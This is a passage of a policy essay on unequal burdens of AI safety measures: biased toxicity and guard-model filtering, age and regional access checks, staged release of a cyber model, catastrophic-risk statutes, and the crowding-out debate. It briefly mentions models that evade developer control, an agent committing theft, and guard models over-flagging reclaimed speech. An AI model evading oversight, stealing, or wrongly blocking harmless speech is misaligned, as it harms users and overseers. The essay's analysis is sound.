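*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews earlier research on bias in toxicity classifiers. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues showed that classifiers could wrongly treat words for identity groups as signs of toxicity. A year later, Sap and colleagues found that tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as others to be labelled offensive. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its probable dialect, so missing context caused part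 of the bias. In a 2022 study, labellers with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Moderation based on such labels could therefore remove Black users' posts and leave up abuse against them.

A 2021 study of drag queens on Twitter found that a widely used service rated many of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults to cope with hostility, whereas a white nationalist can express hateful ideas politely. The study looked only at toxicity scores, so it does not show how many of the drag queens' posts would have been removed.

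Similar bias can enter a chatbot through its reward model. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models favored mainstream white English over African American Language. This may help explain why Hofmann and colleagues still found hidden prejudice against the dialect in models trained with human feedback.

### What current filters get wrong

Many platforms are replacing older classifiers with language models that apply a written policy. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight such models on 300 posts containing slurs against Black people, gay people or women. Members of those communities had judged whether each post used the slur as an insult or in a reclaimed sense, for example with pride or affection.

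None of the models' labels reliably matched those of the community members. About 59 percent of the posts used a slur in a reclaimed way, so labeling every post "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two models did better, and only after the researchers had given them definitions. One guard model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use. The models generally did worst on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed.

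Better instructions helped some models, but not always by making them better at telling reclaimed language from insults. When Chance and Chang told the guard model ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed, its F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But it also became more lenient towards real insults, so part of the gain for speakers could come from weaker protection for people who receive abuse. The test was harder than moderation on a real platform in one respect, because the community members had to assume that each writer belonged to the group, while a platform may know something about who is speaking and to whom.

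Sabadin and colleagues measured both kinds of error in 11 languages. The harmless posts they used resembled hate speech, for instance by quoting it to criticise it, and the hateful posts contained no slurs or swearing.

| | Word list | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English: harmless posts flagged | 53% | 26% | 61% |
| English: hateful posts missed | 61% | 9% | 1% |
| Arabic: harmless posts flagged | 4% | 29% | 69% |
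| Arabic: hateful posts missed | 100% | 63% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script: harmless posts flagged | 0% | 20% | 57% |
| Hindi in Latin script: hateful posts missed | 100% | 77% | 40% |

The word list gave Hindi speakers no protection, but an auditor who counted only wrongful blocking would conclude that it served them perfectly. PolyGuard missed few hateful English posts, but it also flagged most of the harmless ones.

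More capable models helped speakers of most languages but not all. Sabadin and colleagues calculated the chance that a system would rate a hateful post as worse than a harmless one, where 50 percent is no better than guessing. The average across nine languages was 65 percent for a small version of Qwen3Guard and 81 percent for a larger one. Arabic rose only from 55 to 59 percent, and Hindi in Latin script stayed at 54. Native speakers did far better on the same posts, so the task is possible.

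These error rates would be much lower for everyday messages, because the posts were deliberately difficult. The guard models were also designed to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells safety software, so they have an interest in finding faults in existing systems. However, they used public test sets and models that others can check.

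### Identity, age and location checks

Access checks restrict people based on who they are or where they live, rather than what they write, as filters do. The case for age checks is strong in principle. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The next month OpenAI said it would estimate users' ages, treat users as under 18 when in doubt, and sometimes ask for identification. It acknowledged that adults would lose some privacy as a result.

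If an age check mistakes an adult for a child, she can correct the error only if she has acceptable proof of age. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people, mostly in poorer countries, have no official proof of identity. About half are children, so such a check could exclude far fewer adults than that, and many of those adults may not be online.

Estimating age from a face requires no documents, but it is less accurate for some groups. In a 2024 test of six programs, the National Institute of Standards and Technology found that errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's. Collecting documents also creates a risk for people who do have them. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age.

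Migrants can fail an identity check even with a valid passport. In April 2025 OpenAI said that developers might have to verify their organisation before using its most advanced models. Verification would require an identity document from a country where OpenAI offers its services. An Iranian refugee in Germany, for example, lives in a supported country but has a passport from an unsupported one, so she may have to wait until Germany gives her a document that OpenAI accepts.

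Regional restrictions exclude many more people. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, Russia or Iran, partly because of legal and security risks. These restrictions may make it harder for hostile governments to misuse models, but a government has more ways to obtain a model than a student or a small clinic does. Regional restrictions can also affect people who live elsewhere. In 2018 the messaging company Slack closed the accounts of some people in North America and Europe because they had once connected from Iran. Slack later apologised.

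Account bans can magnify small differences in error rates. Suppose a platform bans anyone its filter flags three times in a year, and two people each send 200 harmless messages. If the filter wrongly flags 0.5 percent of one person's messages and 1 percent of the other's, and the errors are independent, their chances of a ban are about 8 percent and 32 percent, so doubling the error rate makes a ban four times as likely. Appeals can correct this, but an appeal is harder to write in a second language. Companies that publish the number of accounts they ban rarely say which countries or languages the users came from, so the burden on each group is unknown.

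### Who gets powerful cyber models first

Some AI models are now so good at finding flaws in software that their developers release them in stages. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. About 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access.

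The argument for giving large software makers access to the model first is that their repairs reach almost everyone. If Microsoft uses the model to fix a flaw in Windows, a village clinic that runs Windows benefits without having access to the model. General release would have given criminals the model at the same time as software makers.

However, the clinic benefits only once it installs the fix.

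days at risk = day the defender installs the fix − day attackers can use the flaw

A defender who installs a fix before attackers can use the flaw is never at risk from it. Suppose a bank installs a fix after 5 days and a small hospital after 60. If attackers need 30 days to learn to exploit the flaw, the bank is never at risk and the hospital is at risk for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 3 days, the bank is at risk for 2 days and the hospital for 57. Giving software makers a head start helps the hospital most if the hospital also gets help installing fixes.

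Even CISA, the US government's cyberdefence agency, did not get full access to Mythos Preview until June, about two months after the announcement, and it still had no clear guidance from the White House (DiMolfetta, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, 2026). That month Anthropic offered states and other government agencies $100,000 in credits to test Mythos, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026). Anthropic capped the group at 100 members, while the United States has about 90,000 local governments. Credits are also of limited use to a council with nobody to fix the flaws the model finds.

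More help for small defenders followed, though much of it was still at an early stage:

- In August a civil-society project called DEF CON Franklin planned to pay security companies to protect rural water systems. It was still looking for grants, and its founder said the federal government would ultimately have to step in, as Geller (2026) reports in *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*.
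- In September the non-profit Center for Internet Security and OpenAI started a pilot for state and local governments, many of which have few security staff, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026). A year earlier, the federal government had stopped funding the centre's threat-sharing service for the same governments.
- In October the US government launched a programme of free help for rural hospitals, described in Geller (2026), *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals*.

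Announcements indicate that support began to reach small American defenders within about six months, but they do not show how many hospitals or water systems became safer.

Poorer countries probably get less help fixing their software. All the companies that Anthropic named as its first partners are based in the United States. Their fixes work in any country, but only on software that the maker still supports, and a hospital with little money is more likely to use old machines with unsupported software. The fixes also don't protect a tax system or payment app that a local company wrote, unless someone with access to a capable model examines it too.

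### When the same people bear the cost and the harm

Weaker safety measures would not always help communities with little power. Suppose members of a minority group receive 10,000 messages, 200 of them abusive. A strict filter stops 160 of the abusive messages and wrongly blocks 490 harmless ones. A lenient filter stops 100 and wrongly blocks 98. The lenient filter lets through 392 more harmless messages and 60 more abusive ones, so it is better only if one abusive message does less harm than blocking about 6.5 harmless ones. That may be true of crude jokes but is unlikely to be true of threats.

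Better training data can avoid this choice by reducing both errors. The dataset doesn't have to be huge. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a Hindi project in which 40,000 carefully filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. Projects that collect examples from native speakers cost more. One dataset of hate speech in 15 African languages took more than 20 institutions to build, according to Mustafa and Wu. The speakers who label such data may also have to read more abuse, as the workers in Nairobi did.

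Whether an access check's protection justifies its burden depends on how easily people can correct a mistake. A service that accepts several kinds of proof and answers appeals quickly can protect children with less burden on adults who lack documents. Regional bans are harder to justify this way because no document or appeal will help someone who lives in a banned country.

Staged release has the strongest case, because small hospitals would also suffer from an early general release. Researchers at the University of Minnesota estimated in 2023 that ransomware attacks on US hospitals had killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. St. Margaret's Health, a small hospital group in rural Illinois, closed in 2023 and cited a ransomware attack as one reason. Releasing the most capable models to everyone at once would help such hospitals find security flaws, but it would also help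 their attackers, and the hospitals have fewer people to respond. They would probably gain more from paid staff who install fixes quickly than from earlier access to the models.

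## What rules on catastrophic risk count and leave out

Anthropic decided for itself who would get Claude Mythos Preview first, but lawmakers have begun to regulate how developers handle dangers of this kind. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union has its own rules, and several AI companies have written internal ones. All these laws and rules depend on a definition of very large harm, which determines what a developer has to look for.

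### What counts as a catastrophe

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its text, available as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

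- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or commits an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

California law defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Companies that develop such models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that the law sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release. It mainly requires developers to disclose what they do and keep their own promises.

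The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies the definition almost word for word. It will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act gives developers less time to report an incident than California does and allows larger fines for repeated violations. In both states, only the attorney general can seek these fines.

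The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk without setting a threshold for deaths or financial damage. The risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models, and it must significantly affect the European market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through the products built on a model. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter requires them to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

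The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold than either state. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, loss of control | Same | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself |
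| Size of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property, in one incident | Same | No fixed number | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ calculations | Same | Presumed above 10²⁵ | OpenAI's most capable models |
| Who must act | The developer, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | The company that puts the model on the EU market | OpenAI's safety group advises and its leaders decide |
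| Who receives reports | California's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovering an incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | The EU's AI Office, within 2 to 15 days under the code | A committee of OpenAI's board, and the public in summary |

The bottom row leaves out the people most likely to suffer from an incident. Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and publish yearly summaries that do not identify the company. Secrecy can be sensible when a report describes an unfixed security flaw, but it means a town might never learn which model disrupted its water supply.

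### Why dispersed harm falls outside

The Southaven turbines show how these conditions work together. At the estimated 4.4 deaths a year, reaching 50 deaths would take

50 ÷ 4.4 ≈ 11 years

Most of the dirtier turbines are due to leave in 2027, so the fleet would probably never cause more than 50 deaths. Serious injuries also count toward the total, which might pass 50 sooner if a court accepted severe asthma attacks as serious injuries.

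Even if exhaust from the turbines killed 51 people in one afternoon, the deaths would fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The law covers harm from the "development" or "use" of a model, which could include burning gas to run Grok, but it also requires the model itself to have helped with a weapon, committed a serious act without supervision or evaded control. The harm must also come from a single incident, which hardly describes pollution from dozens of turbines over several years.

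An earlier version of the bill covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" but required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Legislators later halved the casualty threshold but removed "scheme" and "course of conduct". Suppose an AI agent stole $2,000 from each of 600,000 pensioners over a year, or $1.2 billion in all. The earlier wording would have covered this as a scheme. Under the final wording, the attorney general would have to argue that all the thefts were one incident, a term the law does not define.

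Robodebt would also have fallen outside SB 53, although its unlawful claims came to more than US$1 billion. That would be true even if a frontier model had calculated the debts, because officials were running the scheme and it harmed people one at a time over several years. SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity of the US federal government. This exclusion matters to people who depend on federal benefits or face deportation, because the government's use of AI may affect them more than anyone else's.

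Measuring harm by property value creates a different inequality. Destroying 2,000 homes worth $500,000 each causes $1 billion in damage, but reaching that total with homes worth $50,000 each takes 20,000 of them. A cyberattack that destroys the same number of homes is therefore more likely to count in a rich district than in a poor one. Tenants may lose their homes without losing much property of their own, whereas the casualty threshold counts a tenant and a landlord equally. Both state laws exclude falls in the value of shares, so a stock-market loss cannot qualify as a catastrophe on its own.

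OpenAI's framework excludes slow harm more openly. The company closely tracks a category of risk only if the possible harm is severe, plausible, measurable, new and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last condition is reasonable, because a company cannot wait for the first engineered pandemic before it prepares. But whether a harm can be remedied depends on who has to remedy it. A wrongly reclaimed childcare allowance is easy to repay in principle, yet thousands of Dutch parents are still waiting for compensation.

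A definition could cover much more. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, include harm that spreads through other industries, such as when AI makes oil extraction cheaper and leads to more drilling. They want developers to assess a model's whole life cycle before releasing it and to weigh its social benefits against environmental harm and injustice. Such an assessment would include the Southaven turbines. Schön and colleagues accept that such effects are uncertain and hard to quantify, which would make it difficult to write a threshold a court could apply.

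### The case for a division of labour

Supporters of these laws can reply that the laws leave out pollution and discrimination on purpose. Before SB 53, no US statute made an AI developer disclose whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Polluters already needed permits, and employers already had to follow discrimination law and labour law on wages and workplace safety. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, most state AI laws and proposals concern bias, discrimination or consumer protection. On this view, New York was filling a gap left by other states' AI laws.

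Catastrophes may also need a different kind of law. Courts can order a company to compensate someone it wrongly refused a job, but they cannot meaningfully compensate the victims of a pandemic, and the company responsible could not afford to pay them. Rules on catastrophe therefore have to work beforehand, through tests and early warnings. They also have to be narrow enough for a small office to enforce. If California's emergency officials received a report of every wrongly rejected job application, they might overlook a report that a model had escaped control.

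Under both state laws, the new duties add to those in existing law and do not limit anyone's existing rights. SB 53 overrides local rules only if they were adopted since 2025 and specifically govern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a Californian city can still limit the noise from a data centre. In the collection by Akinwumi and colleagues, Burrows likewise stresses that automated hiring tools must comply with existing federal and state law.

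This is a convincing answer to the complaint that SB 53 does not mention turbines. A fire code does not cover unpaid wages either, and few people would call it unjust for that reason. But the answer assumes that other laws protect people well enough. If they don't, dividing the work among different laws does not help victims of pollution or discrimination.

### What has happened to the other laws since 2025

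The United States has weakened much of its protection for communities facing environmental harm. In January 2025 President Trump revoked a 1994 order that required federal agencies to address disproportionate environmental harm to minority and low-income communities. In March the Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would close its environmental justice offices, and in July Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres. The Clean Air Act remains in force, and the NAACP has sued xAI under it, but the Justice Department is trying to end the lawsuit.

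The federal government has also scaled back civil-rights enforcement. Under the legal principle of disparate impact, a policy can be discriminatory if it harms one group much more than another without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended it to. The principle is well suited to cases about algorithms, because a program has no intent to prove. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases the lowest priority, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission later told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department removed the principle from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

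The effect depends on whether victims can sue without the government's help. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the civil-rights law that governs federally funded programmes. So if a federally funded state agency issues permits that burden Black neighbourhoods more, residents depend on federal officials to enforce the disparate-impact rules. Job applicants can bring such claims themselves, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law. In May 2025 a judge let Derek Mobley pursue an age-discrimination claim against the software company Workday on behalf of other rejected applicants over 40. The claim has not been proven, but the case shows that scattered victims can sometimes act together.

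Colorado passed a stronger rule in its 2024 AI Act, which required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The legislature first postponed its start from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law due to start in January 2027. The new law still requires notices and human review for people who receive an adverse decision, but drops the general duty to prevent discrimination.

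The EU has kept its rules on discrimination and welfare decisions but delayed them. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. The rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and eligibility for public benefits, were due to take effect in August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone most of them until December 2027, partly because technical standards were not ready. Developers of the most powerful models therefore had to assess systemic risk more than two years before a city would have to meet the high-risk rules for a welfare model like Amsterdam's.

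The EU has also weakened planned protections for data workers in other countries. Its supply chain directive would require companies to look for labour abuses among their contractors, including those abroad. In December 2025 EU lawmakers agreed to limit the directive to very large companies and delay it until 2029. It may still cover the biggest technology companies, but it won't protect the workers in Nairobi before then.

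These changes weaken the division-of-labour argument, but they do not show that catastrophic-risk laws caused the retreat. In the United States, the same administration has attacked both kinds of law. According to the consultancy ML Strategies, a draft executive order from November 2025 named SB 53 and Colorado's AI Act as part of a "patchwork" that the federal government should replace. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* reports that the draft called SB 53 "premised on the purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk. The final order, signed that December, directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that it also threatened some broadband funding for states with "onerous" AI laws.

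### How a safety law could remove other protections

A safety law could make unequal burdens worse through pre-emption, in which a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one. Major technology industry associations want Congress to replace differing state AI laws with one national standard. ML Strategies reports that hundreds of civil-society, labour and consumer groups oppose this, partly because they fear losing civil-rights protections. Congress could make a deal that gives safety advocates a law on catastrophic risk and gives companies relief from state laws on other subjects.

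*Be It Enacted*, published in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, proposes a bargain close to this one. A federal law would impose transparency duties on developers and, for three years, stop states from passing AI-specific laws on algorithmic discrimination, algorithmic pricing, disclosure and mental health. General civil-rights and consumer law would still apply to AI. That exception would protect people in theory, but if federal enforcement weakened, a state could not respond by passing its own law on discriminatory algorithms.

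A narrower, bipartisan House draft would have required large developers to address catastrophic risks and barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft would have left some state AI rules in place, as eWeek points out, but development can be hard to separate from use.

The state laws that address harm closest to its source would be the most vulnerable. A law that makes employers audit their hiring software would probably remain in force because it regulates the use of AI, and so would a limit on generator exhaust because it regulates ordinary pollution. But a law that makes developers test their models for racial bias before release could be struck down, because testing is part of development. So could a law that sets working conditions for people who label training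 data, if a court decided that it targeted AI.

Some supporters of federal safety rules share the concern about pre-emption. In July, Bullock (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it "net-negative as written" because it would override so many state laws. Later that month, Representative Jay Obernolte and several colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

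On October 16, 2026, Politico published another proposal, a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone.

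The Anthropic draft is therefore a poor example of a safety law that sacrifices discrimination law. The main objection to it is that it would weaken protection against catastrophe. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft would replace the laws in California, New York and Illinois with a system weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

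Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. But the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. A small town with little influence in Washington could no longer seek that protection from its own state.

Anthropic first defended the proposal, and a spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After safety advocates criticized it, the company's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that in December the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he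 had not read the text and that his staff had gone beyond their task. In June the company had urged Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*. The draft fits that position only if its safeguards are rigorous, which critics dispute.

Whether federal law overrides state AI laws matters more as states strengthen them. In November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed emergency power to shut down AI systems, baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight and a limit on AI that improves itself (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). A federal law that overrode these measures would remove protections from rich and poor Californians alike, but poorer residents would be less able to replace them, for example by paying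 for private security or moving away from danger.

### Protections that reach more people

Whistleblower rules can help people who will never know that a model endangered them. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, and from using contracts to silence them. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

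SB 53's whistleblower protection, however, covers few workers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed it. The final text covers only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, though other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law. A data worker employed by a contractor in Nairobi would not qualify under SB 53, even if she were the first to notice something dangerous in a model's answers. The act also would not release her from a secrecy agreement about her working conditions.

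The rules on incident reports are broader than the definition of catastrophe. The threshold of 50 does not apply to a loss of control, which a developer must report if it injures even one person. Members of the public can also submit reports, so a hospital or a small town can alert the state directly. But California's office must review developers' reports, while it can choose whether to review those from the public. A community without lawyers or technical experts will also find it harder to write a report that officials take seriously.

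SB 53 also requires developers to list the languages that each new frontier model supports. This is a useful start, but they do not have to show how well the model's safeguards work in each language. The law would also create a 14-member group to plan CalCompute, a public computing service meant to widen access to AI research, but only if the state funds this part of the law. The Speaker of the Assembly would appoint three members to represent labour organisations, which would not choose any members themselves.

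The EU's code goes furthest towards including unequal harm. Developers must always assess four risks and consider whether their models create others. The code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health and harm to the environment. Its reporting rules also cover a single death and serious violations of fundamental rights. A developer could still decide that a particular form of discrimination is not systemic. The code would also probably not cover harm from turbines, because a risk must come from the model's capabilities. xAI signed the safety chapter, while Meta refused to sign any of the code.

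By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The law does not require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

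## Whether work on catastrophic risk comes at the expense of present harms

Even if a law on catastrophic risk leaves every other protection in place, it can do damage by taking attention, researchers and money needed to address present harms. Critics have made this argument since at least 2023, and there is now some evidence to test it.

### The crowding-out argument

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It cited a paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and three colleagues, who objected to the letter. They wrote that hype about AI "steers the discourse to the risks of imagined 'powerful digital minds'", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In a summary titled *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru's research institute, DAIR, wrote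 that the four wanted regulators to work on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

In May 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The philosopher Émile Torres replied in a series of online posts that elites care about extinction because it would kill them too. Torres argued that marginalised groups would lose if AI killed everyone, but that they also lose if money goes to hypothetical disasters while their own problems continue (HOLO's *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (2023) has an edited version of the posts).

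In a later paper, summarised in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, to ideas from twentieth-century eugenics. They also accuse the people building AGI of using the language of safety "to evade accountability". This accusation is about motives, and could be true even if safety research did not come at the expense of work on present harms.

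The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how a focus on AGI might crowd out concern for present harms. If AGI will soon solve the hardest problems, almost any present harm looks acceptable. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has defended the climate harm from data centres on these grounds. Nurses and parents who know how AI works in a hospital or classroom then lose influence to technical experts. The institute thinks warnings about extinction have much the same effect as the industry's promises, because they too make AI look all-powerful.

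More than 100 organisations and experts, including civil-rights groups and unions, signed a letter saying that Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI", as Cantwell-Corn (2023) reports in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech*. Amnesty International UK's *Sunak's AI summit should consider possible discriminatory impact* notes that a week earlier the prime minister had praised AI as a way to catch benefit fraudsters.

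Four claims in this argument can be tested: that talk of catastrophe makes the public care less about present harms, draws researchers away from them, diverts funding from them, and moves them down governments' agendas. For each, the critics need to show that present harms would otherwise have received more attention or resources.

### Public attention

The best evidence is on whether talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's immediate harms, and most of it goes against the critics. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly American. Some participants read five news headlines about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

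The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The main sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where readers of these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

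These experiments provide little evidence about lawmakers. Participants could rate both dangers as serious, but a legislator with time for one hearing has to choose a subject. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction and treats the effect on funding and regulation as an open question. Hoes and Gilardi also measured reactions to a handful of headlines, not to years of news coverage.

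Warnings about extinction may not be very effective at winning support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children motivated them most, and those about existential risk least. Campaigners who worry mainly about catastrophe therefore have a practical reason to talk about present harms. The public also worries about such harms. In a 2026 poll reported in *AI May Threaten Humanity One Day* (Mollenkamp and Amistoso, 2026), about 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment.

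### Research

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers, chosen from 2,783 candidates found by searching two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work and following references from 11 influential papers. When the papers were grouped by the type of risk they addressed, the largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails when its input is slightly corrupted. Only some papers in the smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, discussed existential risk directly.

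Most AI safety research published before the review's search ended in November 2023 was ordinary engineering. But this does not show that the field served communities with little power. Blurred images, for example, are a present problem that does not affect these communities more than others. The search also looked for variants of "safe", "robust" and "align", so a paper on racial bias would appear only if it used one of those words. The results therefore cannot show how the amount of work on catastrophe compares with the amount on discrimination. The review also left out most preprints, company research and online forums, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears.

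AI safety and AI ethics seem to be separate fields. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that more than 80 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. But separate fields don't necessarily compete. Someone who studies whether a model might deceive its developers could otherwise have worked on making models more powerful, and nobody knows how many of these researchers would have studied welfare algorithms.

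The two fields can also share methods. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model reaches its outputs, could expose a plan to deceive or a hidden reliance on race.

### Money

The gap in funding is easier to see. AlgorithmWatch reports in a position paper that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, has made $336 million in grants for AI safety research. Catherine Bracy runs TechEquity, which helped survey American data workers. She writes in *The Critics are Right* that progressive groups are "simply not as well funded" as groups on the right or AI safety groups.

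Public funding in Britain is similarly unbalanced. The government gave £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. Its main grant scheme for reducing bias in AI provided just over £465,000, according to the UK government's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025). The comparison is a little unfair because permanent regulators also deal with discrimination, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission has only about £17 million a year for all of equality law.

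Unequal funding does not prove that work on catastrophic risk takes money from work on present harms. Open Philanthropy's other large causes include global health and farm animal welfare. If it had spent less on AI safety, the money might have gone to malaria prevention rather than to audits of hiring software. In that case, some people with very little power did lose out, but they were not the people most versions of the argument are about. Foundations with other priorities have also increased their spending. In October 2025, a group that included the MacArthur and Ford foundations promised $500 million over five years to make AI serve the public better.

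All these sums are tiny compared with what companies spend on AI itself. According to Scherer's *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, large technology companies expected to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. That is nearly 2,000 times Open Philanthropy's $336 million.

### Political priority

The critics' case is stronger on political agendas. US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. By September 2023, the Commission's president was repeating the extinction statement. But a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract from immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent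 cultural imposition*.

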